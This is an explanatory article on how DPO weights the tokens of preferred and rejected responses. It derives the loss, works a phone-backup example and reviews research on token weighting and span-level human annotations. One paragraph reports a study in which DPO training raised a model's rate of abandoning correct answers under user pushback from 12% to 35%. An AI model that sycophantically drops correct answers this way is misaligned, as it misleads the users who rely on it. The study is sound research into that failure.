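# Why DPO gives every part of a response equal weight, and how human preferences differ

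## How DPO learns from a single judgment on two responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which had been the usual way to train a model on human judgments.

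The judgment compares whole responses, which may each contain both good and bad sentences. A common complaint about DPO is that it encourages a false sentence in the preferred response as much as everything around it. Whether this complaint is right depends on the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) and on what the comparisons contain.

### Probabilities and preference pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as

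$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ stands for the model, which this literature calls a policy. Such products are tiny. If every token of a 60-token response had probability one half, the response would have a probability of just under $10^{-18}$. Practitioners therefore work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here about −41.6).

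DPO normally starts from a model that has already been trained to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. It then trains the model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The label indicates which response is better but doesn't rate the parts of either one.

People supplied many of the early labels. Rafailov and colleagues used a dataset of 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two responses with a label showing which one a person preferred. They also used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For an experiment on film reviews, they used a sentiment classifier to label the pairs. They also tested whether the language model GPT-4 could replace human raters of summaries. On pairs of fairly similar quality, GPT-4 agreed with people 67 to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions,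 while people agreed with one another 65% of the time. Where one summary was usually much worse, all of these figures rose to between 85 and 87%. A single label on a close pair is therefore noisy, whether it comes from a person or a model.

Much of the labelling has since been automated. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In 125,000 pairs, a larger model's response was always labelled as chosen and a much smaller model's as rejected, without anyone comparing the texts. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from 23 models. The last 10,000 pairs come from multi-turn conversations.

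Other developers combine judgments from people and models. For a small chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, assembled over 100,000 pairs. A reward model, a separate network trained to score responses, ranked the writing samples, and people annotated the pairs that test whether a response follows its instructions. Mistral's report *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a softer label. A reward model estimates the probability that each of two responses is the better one, and the training loss uses that probability instead of a win-or-lose label, though it is still a single number for the whole response.

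### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons one needs some account of how quality produces choices. DPO takes its account from the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$. The probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

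$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The derivation of DPO relies on this property. The preference model gives each response one score, which combines whatever an annotator thought about separate sentences. It also assumes that one scoring rule fits everybody, and Liu and colleagues point out that this can bias the trained model towards majority tastes.

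RLHF uses Bradley–Terry to train a reward model on the labels. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. This process requires running several networks and sampling new text throughout training. DPO uses some algebra to eliminate the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

### From reward to loss

The starting point is the goal that RLHF already had. For each prompt, find the policy that earns the most reward while staying near the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training:

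$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ is an average over responses drawn from the policy. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the positive number $\beta$ (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over those same responses. Without a penalty, the policy could start producing texts on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

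This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$. Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

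With this definition, the average equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the KL divergence depends on the policy. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose only two responses were possible, the reference model gave each a probability of one half, and their rewards were 1 and 0. The probability of the better response would rise to 73% with $\beta = 1$ and above 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model.

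The trouble lies in $Z(x)$, the normalising term that makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{300}$ responses of 60 tokens alone. Nobody can compute that sum. But the solution also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

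Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference. What remains predicts the annotator's choice from quantities that a computer can evaluate: the probabilities that two language models assign to two given texts. Training looks for the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable, which means minimising

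$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ now averages over $\mathcal{D}$, the dataset of preference pairs. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the set of internal parameters that training adjusts. The symbols $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are as before. Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, $s_\theta(x, y)$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a response. It is called the response's implicit reward because it is the score that DPO in effect assigns to the response. The margin is the expression inside $\sigma$, which is the implicit reward of the chosen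 response minus that of the rejected one.

Dropping $Z(x)$ loses nothing in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Under mild conditions, every reward function is equivalent in this sense to some policy's implicit reward.

At the start of training, the policy normally equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-ratio of the chosen response to 5 and lowers that of the rejected response to −5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper, the margin is now 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Log-ratios of 12 and 2 would give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between them.

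Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. That factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method that raised one probability and lowered the other without this factor, it produced summaries that repeated the word "when" over and over. In the same paper, an AI judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the standard reinforcement-learning method at its best.

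This derivation treats a complete response as a single choice, even though the model writes it token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point this out in *From r to Q* and show that the same loss also has a token-by-token form.

The loss also does not account for the reason behind a label. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer after the user objected. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, DPO on the pairs labelled by the larger-model rule raised this rate from 12% to 35%. Training with the chosen and rejected labels swapped lowered it to 0.6%. The researchers found no overt examples of this behaviour anywhere in the Olmo 3 preference data. But the larger model was far more prone to it than the smaller one, and the policy learned this difference, even though the rule was intended to improve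 answers in general.

### Where DPO is used now

DPO is no longer the default for frontier models. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers and Nathan Lambert, who both worked on Olmo 3, say it has dropped out of the leading published recipes since early 2025 as large-scale reinforcement learning took over. Lambert still expects it to help teams building a recipe from scratch. Open and smaller models still use it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues put a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Olmo 3* (2025). *Limite 1B* (November 2026), a report on a small model, includes a short DPO run before reinforcement learning.

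### An example: backing up phone photos

In an invented example, a user asks, "How do I back up my phone photos to the cloud, and can I delete them from the phone afterwards?" The service syncs the phone and the cloud, so deleting a photo from one also deletes it from the other. The model generates two responses of 60 tokens each, and each response has three segments.

| Response | Segment | Content | Tokens |
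|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | C1 | Clear steps for switching on sync | 30 |
| Chosen | C2 | How to check that the upload finished | 20 |
| Chosen | C3 | The false claim that deleting from the phone never affects the synced copy | 10 |
| Rejected | R1 | A correct warning that deletion removes synced photos everywhere | 15 |
| Rejected | R2 | Vague steps for switching on sync | 25 |
| Rejected | R3 | An irrelevant passage on storage plans | 20 |

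The annotator picks the first response for its clear steps. The annotator may have missed the false claim, or noticed it and thought the steps mattered more. The data don't record which, because they contain only the prompt, the two responses and which one was preferred. R1, the one passage that would have saved the user's photos, is in the rejected response.

In *GAW-PO*, a proposal for changing how DPO penalises rejected responses, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) write that a rejected response is rarely wrong from beginning to end and may contain valid facts or correct intermediate calculations. The DPO loss nonetheless uses a single log-ratio for each whole response. Training on this pair raises the probability of the first response, which contains the false claim (C3), relative to the second, which contains the warning (R1). Does the model then learn to make the false claim and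 leave out the warning?

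## What equal weight means in the DPO loss

The DPO loss compares two whole responses using a sum over their tokens. The complaint that DPO gives everything equal weight can refer to three properties of that sum. Every token has the same coefficient, but segments do not have equal weight and tokens do not receive equal updates.

### One log-ratio per token

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, for the policy and for the reference model alike. Subtracting the reference model's sum from the policy's gives the log-ratio of a response $y$ with $T$ tokens:

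$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t, \qquad a_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $a_t$ is the log-ratio of a single token. It is positive if training has made the token more likely at that point in the text, and negative if less likely. A token whose probability rises from 0.25 to 0.30 has a log-ratio of 0.18.

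The margin of a preference pair is then

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} a_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} a_t^l\right]$$

where $w$ marks the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one. The loss on the pair is still $-\log \sigma(m)$. Writing out the terms has changed nothing except what is visible: each token contributes one log-ratio, and the same $\beta$ multiplies all of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, describe this as a weight of 1 on every term. A token weight in this sense is a number that multiplies one token's log-ratio, and the methods that change DPO's weights replace some of the 1s with other numbers.

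### One factor for every update

Each training step moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the negative of the gradient. Putting the token sum into the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived for whole responses gives, for one pair,

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l)\right]$$

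Each term in the brackets is the direction the parameters must move in to make one token more likely at its position. Terms for tokens in the chosen response have a plus sign, and terms for tokens in the rejected response have a minus sign. The reference model is frozen, so it has no term in the brackets and matters only through the margin.

The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, shrinks as the margin grows, but at any given step it is the same for all 120 tokens of the two answers about phone photos. It has a plus sign for the clear instructions (C1) and the false claim (C3), and a minus sign for the correct warning (R1) and the irrelevant passage on storage plans (R3).

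### The photo example in numbers

Suppose that after some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the token log-ratios in each segment add up as follows.

| Segment | Content | Tokens | Sum of log-ratios | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Clear steps | 30 | +0.6 | 0.06 |
| C2 | Checking the upload | 20 | +0.4 | 0.04 |
| C3 | False claim | 10 | +0.2 | 0.02 |
| R1 | Correct warning | 15 | −0.3 | 0.03 |
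| R2 | Vague steps | 25 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| R3 | Storage plans | 20 | −0.4 | 0.04 |

The chosen response has a log-ratio of 1.2 and the rejected one −1.2, so the margin is 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24. The policy's implied probability that the annotator prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.24)$, or about 0.56. The loss is 0.58, down from 0.69 at the start. The factor that scales every token's update is 0.1 × 0.44, or about 0.044.

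R1's contribution is positive because the warning has become less likely. On this pair, making the warning less likely lowers the loss in the same way as making the clear steps more likely.

If we move 0.2 from C1 to C3, both segments stand at +0.4. The policy becomes less likely to give the clear steps and more likely to make the false claim, but the chosen response still has a log-ratio of 1.2, so the margin is still 0.24 and the loss is still 0.58. Moving 0.2 from C3 to C1 instead would return the false claim to its probability under the reference model, again with a loss of 0.58. All three policies fit this label equally well. Other pairs may fit one of them better than the rest, which is how DPO could learn different rewards for different tokens.

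### Equal coefficients

So the complaint is correct about coefficients. Raising the log-ratio of any token in the chosen response by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.001, whether the token belongs to a useful instruction or a falsehood. The same increase for any token in the rejected response lowers the margin by 0.001.

These coefficients cancel in one case. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO on tasks where a model extracts structured records from a text, and the two responses in a pair are often nearly identical. As long as both responses begin with the same tokens, each of those tokens appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, after the same preceding text, so the two terms cancel. If both photo answers opened with "Yes, you can", those words would have no effect on the loss.

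The cancelling stops at the first token that differs. After that point, even the same word has different text before it, so its probability can differ between the two responses. DPO pushes the probability of "sync" up in the clear steps and down in the vague steps, and the two pushes need not balance.

### Segments count by their length

The DPO loss has no term for a sentence or a claim. Each segment has one coefficient per token, so C1 has 30 of the chosen response's 60 coefficients and C3 has 10. In the table, the log-probability of each chosen token has risen by 0.02 on average and that of each rejected token has fallen by the same amount, so each segment's contribution is proportional to its token count.

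Nobody chose these proportions, which depend on how many tokens each part takes. Writing the warning in 45 tokens instead of 15 would triple the number of its terms in the loss without giving the user any more information. The tokenizer also affects the proportions, since a long drug name may take several tokens while "not" takes one. Many errors are short, so they account for few of the coefficients. If the only error in C3 were the word "never", it would account for one coefficient in 60, however much damage it did to the user's photos.

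A short false sentence in a chosen response therefore gets only a small share of the reinforcement, so DPO does not encourage it as much as the other segments. The drawback is clearer in rejected responses. When a response is rejected for one wrong word, nearly all of the negative coefficients apply to text that had nothing to do with the rejection.

In their extraction tasks, Fodeh and colleagues found that the tokens that decided whether a record was correct, such as labels, quoted evidence and links between records, made up about 20.0% of the output in a dataset of patient messages and 13.4% in a dataset of scientific text. The rest was brackets, quotation marks, field names and other formatting. They call the spread of the training signal over these unimportant tokens "gradient dilution".

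Machine-readable records are an extreme case because most of their text is scaffolding, but ordinary conversation also has plenty of filler. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 distinct tokens made up 55.1% of the response text in Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Very frequent tokens are mostly words like "the" and "of", punctuation and formatting marks.

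They also tested how well such tokens predict people's choices. PairRM, an off-the-shelf ranking model, matched the human label on 67.8% of pairs when given the complete responses. It matched 61.4% with the frequent tokens removed and 51.7% with only the frequent tokens left, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Removing words makes a text incoherent, so neither of the last two figures cleanly measures what the tokens contribute in context. The gap between them is still large enough to suggest that more than half of DPO's equal coefficients apply to tokens that, by themselves, are almost useless for predicting which response people preferred.

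The percentages don't measure how much harm this does, because a token's coefficient is only one of the factors that determine how far its probability moves. For most commas, the other factors are very small.

### Updates depend on how likely the token already was

At every position the model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the token that actually appears in the response has probability $p$. To make it more likely, the gradient of its log-probability raises its own score in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers the score of every other token $j$ in proportion to that token's probability $p_j$. Dutulescu and colleagues add up the sizes of these changes:

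$$(1-p) + \sum_{j \neq y_t} p_j = 2(1-p)$$

The sum over the other tokens is $1-p$, because all the probabilities add up to 1. A token with probability 0.1 therefore gets a push of size 1.8, and a token with probability 0.99 gets one of size 0.02. The first push is 90 times as large, though both tokens have the same coefficient in the loss. In the photo example, multiplying the pushes by the common factor of 0.044 gives 0.079 and 0.0009.

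This can reverse the order that token counts suggest. Suppose the model gives the word "never" in C3 a probability of 0.1, and gives 0.99 to each of the other nine tokens in that segment and to all 30 tokens of C1. The pushes in C3 add up to 1.98, nearly all of it on one word, while those in C1 add up to 0.6. The false claim has a third as many tokens as the clear steps but receives more than three times the total push. If the model were already confident in the false claim, this pair would hardly strengthen it.

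The size of each token's push also changes during training. It shrinks for a chosen token as that token's probability approaches 1, and grows for a rejected token as its probability falls, up to a limit of 2. However, the common factor shrinks at the same time if the margin is growing.

All of this concerns the model's outputs, but training changes its parameters. The relation seems to hold for the parameters too, though more loosely. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that, in reinforcement learning, the size of a token's gradient over all the parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p$. *ConfPO* (2025), which studies preference training and so is closer to DPO, reports a high correlation between a token's gradient size and the model's confidence in it.

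A push 90 times as large still does not necessarily change behaviour 90 times as much. Saini and colleagues point out that a token's contribution depends on the text before it and on parameters it shares with other tokens. An update meant for one word also changes the probabilities of many others, and even a token with zero weight can become more or less likely because of updates meant for its neighbours.

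Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, had a language model correct only the faulty passages of rejected responses, which showed where each error began and ended. They then tracked token probabilities during DPO training. The first token of an error usually had a low probability, and the later ones had noticeably higher probabilities because the rest of an error is fairly predictable once it has begun.

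With equal coefficients, the heaviest penalty in a rejected response then falls on the word where the error starts, which is roughly where a teacher would mark it. Jiang and colleagues describe this pattern for rejected responses. If errors in chosen responses have the same shape, the effect is less desirable, because the word that makes the passage false gets the strongest encouragement within that passage.

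### Where the uniform sum comes from

In DPO, tokens can contribute different amounts to the total reward even though the loss adds up their rewards uniformly. Training sets the log-ratio of each token, and these log-ratios can differ like the prices on a shop receipt, which are also added with a coefficient of 1. Jiang and colleagues also say that adding up the token rewards uniformly assumes that each token contributes equally to the quality of the response. Many criticisms of DPO rest on some version of this mistaken reading.

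The sum itself has two sources. One is the product rule for token probabilities, known as the chain rule, which is a fact about probabilities and leaves nothing to choose. The other is the RLHF penalty for drifting from the reference model, which has a single strength, $\beta$. The chain rule splits this penalty as well:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta\, a_t\right]$$

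Here $a_t$ is again the log-ratio of the token at position $t$. A given log-ratio incurs the same penalty in the first sentence as in the last, and on a comma as on a medical dose. *From r to Q* starts from a token-by-token penalty like this one, again with one $\beta$, and arrives at the same sum. Neither the chain rule nor the penalty involves annotators' judgment, which enters only through the label. The Bradley–Terry model relates that label to the two responses' total scores.

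For the DPO loss to weight tokens unequally, the penalty must differ between tokens. Huang and colleagues set the penalty on token $t$ to $\beta w_t$, where the weights $w_t$ average 1 over the response. When they repeat the DPO derivation with this change, $w_t$ multiplies the token's log-ratio in the loss.

A heavier weight on a token also keeps the policy closer to the reference model there. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, a token needs a log-ratio of 0.2 to add 0.02 to the margin. With a weight of 2 it needs only 0.1, so a smaller departure from the reference model produces the same reward. Huang and colleagues defend this by arguing that the important tokens dominate the reward, so the policy is most likely to exploit the reward's flaws at those tokens.

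Unequal weights also make the derivation less exact. The original derivation works because it uses real probabilities, which add up to 1 over all possible responses, and weighted ones generally don't. Suppose there are only two possible responses, each a single token with probability 0.5, and each token has a weight of 0.5. The weighted log-probabilities then correspond to values of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, which add up to 1.41. Huang and colleagues accordingly describe the policy they derive as near-optimal, and Dutulescu and colleagues call their weighted loss a surrogate rather than an exact counterpart of the RLHF objective.

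DPO's derivation is thus exact only when every token has a weight of 1. This explains why the method uses equal weights, but it is not evidence that they suit human preferences. Losses with other weights give up the exact derivation, and experiments would have to show whether they make up for this in practice.

### Dividing by length

Token counts also affect how much one response influences training compared with another. A response of 600 tokens has ten times as many terms in the loss as one of 60. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compare the gradients and conclude that longer responses receive larger updates in DPO and can dominate training. In the patient-message data of Fodeh and colleagues, outputs ranged from 35 to 1,140 tokens. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues from the probabilities that DPO is sensitive to length. Every extra token multiplies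 the probability of a response by a number below 1, so the longer response in a pair usually has the lower probability, and this difference influences the direction of DPO's updates.

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, divides the sum by the number of tokens. Its score for a response is

$$s_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

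which is $\beta$ times the average log-probability of a token. SimPO also drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount.

The coefficient of each token is now $\beta/T$, so the coefficients of a response add up to $\beta$, however long it is. Meng and colleagues recommend values of $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. With $\beta = 2.4$, every token in the two photo answers would have a coefficient of 0.04. If the rejected answer were 240 tokens long, each of its tokens would have a coefficient of 0.01.

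SimPO still gives every token in a response the same coefficient. The false claim has 10 of the chosen answer's 60 tokens, and the clear steps have three times as many. But as a side effect, dividing by length makes the same error count for less in a long answer than in a short one. If the chosen answer had 60 more tokens of sound advice, DPO's coefficient on each token of the false claim would stay at 0.1, whereas SimPO's would fall by half.

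Meng and colleagues tested what the division does by removing it from SimPO. Training without it led to long, repetitive text. It also led to worse results on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-adjusted win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one model based on Mistral 7B and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another.

These results do not carry over directly to DPO, which subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. Both tend to fall as a response gets longer, so the subtraction removes part of the effect of length. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. Although the correlation was higher for DPO than for standard SimPO, Meng and colleagues found that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's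 or slightly shorter.

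## Disliked passages inside preferred responses

The complaint about DPO's equal coefficients assumes that chosen responses usually contain parts that do not deserve encouragement. If every part deserved it, equal coefficients would do little harm. The assumption is plausible because a response only has to beat one rival to be chosen. The better of two poor responses is still poor, and people can prefer a response for its strong opening despite a serious mistake near the end. But researchers have seldom directly measured how often chosen responses contain passages that people dislike.

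### Three kinds of disliked passage

Any count of disliked passages depends on how "disliked" is defined. Some passages are bad regardless of what the other response contains, such as the false claim in the photo example that deleting from the phone never affects the synced copy (C3).

Other passages are worse only by comparison with their counterparts in the rejected response. Suppose C3 had read, "Check your sync settings before you delete anything." That is sound advice, but the rejected response handles the same point better because its warning (R1) includes what deletion will do. Someone who read only the chosen response would probably find nothing to mark.

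People also dislike some passages that don't affect their choice. If both photo answers ended with "I hope this helps!", an annotator might find the line irritating but ignore it when choosing, since it counts against both answers equally.

These descriptions can overlap. The original C3 is both false and worse than R1. If the annotator noticed the false claim and still picked the response for its clear steps, the claim affected the judgment, but the steps outweighed it. If the other response had been slightly better, the same claim could have led the annotator to reject this one.

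A better training signal would treat these cases differently. It would make a false claim less likely even when the claim is in the chosen response. A passage that is merely worse than its counterpart may be worth some encouragement, and the main problem there is that DPO discourages the better version in the rejected response. Whole-response labels cannot reveal a dislike that never affects anyone's choice, however many labels are collected.

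### Marking the good and bad parts of an answer

The most direct evidence comes from an annotation study published in December 2025. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about research papers, Wikipedia articles, news stories and Yelp reviews, such as a request for a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's small open model from 2024, answered them using the documents. Annotators saw two answers side by side, highlighted spans they liked or disliked in both, and ticked their reasons on a list. They then chose the better answer and were told to declare a tie only in exceptional cases. The researchers collected the highlights so that the model could rewrite each disliked span and then learn from the edits.

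Across 277 responses, the annotators marked 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones, an average of 4.7 and 0.5 per response. The reasons they could give for disliking a span included factual errors, misattributed sources, wordiness, repetition, lack of depth and simple disagreement, so the total combines false statements with sentences that were only slightly tedious. In one published example, about a review of a nacho restaurant, the revised answer dropped a sentence of preamble and expanded a thin point about toppings, though neither passage was obviously false.

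Annotators could also mark the same words as both liked and disliked, for instance because the content was useful but the style was poor. A single weight per token can't separate the two, because raising it would encourage the style along with the content.

The published table combines the marks for chosen and rejected responses, so it can't directly confirm that chosen responses contain disliked passages. The raw annotations should allow the two to be counted separately, because the annotators marked and judged the same pairs.

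The totals still allow a rough estimate for the chosen responses. Each pair had about 9.4 disliked spans, so if the chosen responses had none, the rejected ones would have averaged about 9.4. If the rejected responses had three times as many as the chosen ones, the chosen ones would still have averaged more than two.

The gap is probably not much wider than that, because the same model wrote both answers and people often disagreed about which was better. Their agreement on the overall choice had a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer were equally likely to win and nobody declared a tie, a kappa of 0.47 would mean that two people made the same choice about 74% of the time. They would presumably have agreed more often if one answer in each pair had been clean and the other full of faults.

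Responses average nearly five marks each, so it would be surprising if most of the chosen ones contained no disliked span. But the average alone doesn't show that chosen responses usually contain one, since a few heavily marked responses could account for much of the total.

Agreement on the exact spans was negligible. Part of the reason may be the instructions, which were to highlight whatever would most quickly direct another person's attention to the problem. One person might highlight a whole paragraph and another only the phrase they disliked. Annotators may also have disliked different things, and exact overlap doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Token weights taken from one person's highlights would therefore reflect that person's marking habits as well as their preferences.

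People can also notice a strange passage and choose the response anyway. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records where people look as they compare two responses. In one example, a user had asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. The chosen response said the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is that "it's used as a weapon", and the annotator's gaze concentrated on those words. The annotator evidently noticed the remark, but gaze doesn't show whether they disliked it, and this is a single case.

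### Error rates sentence by sentence

An older study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), has firmer figures for how much of an answer can be faulty. The researchers selected 15 crowd workers to mark errors in answers to factual questions, and gave them the relevant Wikipedia passages and a human-written answer for reference. The answers came from T5-large, a small model the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples.

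Workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent material in 7,379 of 15,438 sub-sentences (48%). A sub-sentence is a sentence or a part of one set off by a comma or semicolon. They marked incorrect or unverifiable facts in 1,600 of 5,011 sentences (32%). The 5,011 exclude sentences that had only relevance, repetition or coherence errors, because workers did not check the facts in passages they had already marked for those errors.

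They also judged 75% of the answers incomplete. An omission has no tokens, so changing the token weights within an answer cannot penalise what the answer leaves out. A model trained with DPO can learn about the missing material only from a comparison with an answer that includes it.

Like the annotation study, this one does not report errors separately for preferred and rejected answers. Its workers marked only one answer per question, so there were no pairs to compare. Error rates for T5-large are also a poor guide to how often today's models make mistakes. But they do show that many answers can mix good and bad sentences, which is enough to support the premise if people must choose between two such answers.

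The same workers separately compared pairs of answers, and Wu, Hu and colleagues used those choices for ordinary RLHF, which gives each whole response one reward. The resulting model made fewer factual errors but produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. According to automatic detectors, the share of sentences with factual errors fell from 25.1% to 21.9%, while the share of sub-sentences with the other faults rose from 48.7% to 51.8%.

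One explanation is that workers chose the answers with more correct facts, and these answers also contained more padding. The model would then have learned the padding along with the facts, even though the workers disliked it. But the reward model matched the workers' choice on only 57.2% of pairs, so some of the padding may have come from its errors rather than from the workers' preferences.

### Losing segments in a winning video

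Neither set of marks measures whether part of the chosen response is worse than the corresponding part of the rejected one. In ordinary text, it is often unclear which parts correspond. Both photo answers explain how to switch on sync, but only the chosen one explains how to check the upload, and only the rejected one discusses storage plans.

Video makes this easier, because researchers can line up two clips second by second. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) made pairs of clips by adding different noise to the same real video and having a model reconstruct it. Both clips showed much the same action but differed in details, such as whether a limb was distorted. Human annotators compared the clips in one-second segments and could call a segment a tie. Labelling 10,000 pairs this way took about as long as labelling 30,000 pairs with a single judgment each.

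In over 60% of the pairs, each clip was judged better in at least one segment and worse in at least one other. The clip a person preferred overall would therefore contain at least one second that was worse than the same second of the other clip. DPO with a whole-video label would encourage that second along with the rest. Wu, Kag and colleagues argue that this degrades the model by training it on visible flaws.

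The 60% probably overstates how often this happens in the pairs that DPO trains on. When annotators compared whole clips, only about 10,000 of 30,000 pairs had a winner, and the researchers discarded the rest as ties. Pairs in which each clip wins some segments are likely to be harder to judge, so they would end in ties more often. The December 2025 annotators had instructions to avoid ties, so their data would have lost fewer of these mixed pairs.

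A losing segment may also be watchable and still lose to a slightly sharper version. This matters more for language models as they improve. They should make fewer false claims, but one of two excellent answers to the same question can still explain a given point better than the other. Of the three kinds of disliked passage, the kind that is only worse than its counterpart is therefore the least likely to disappear.

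### Steps that hurt a correct solution

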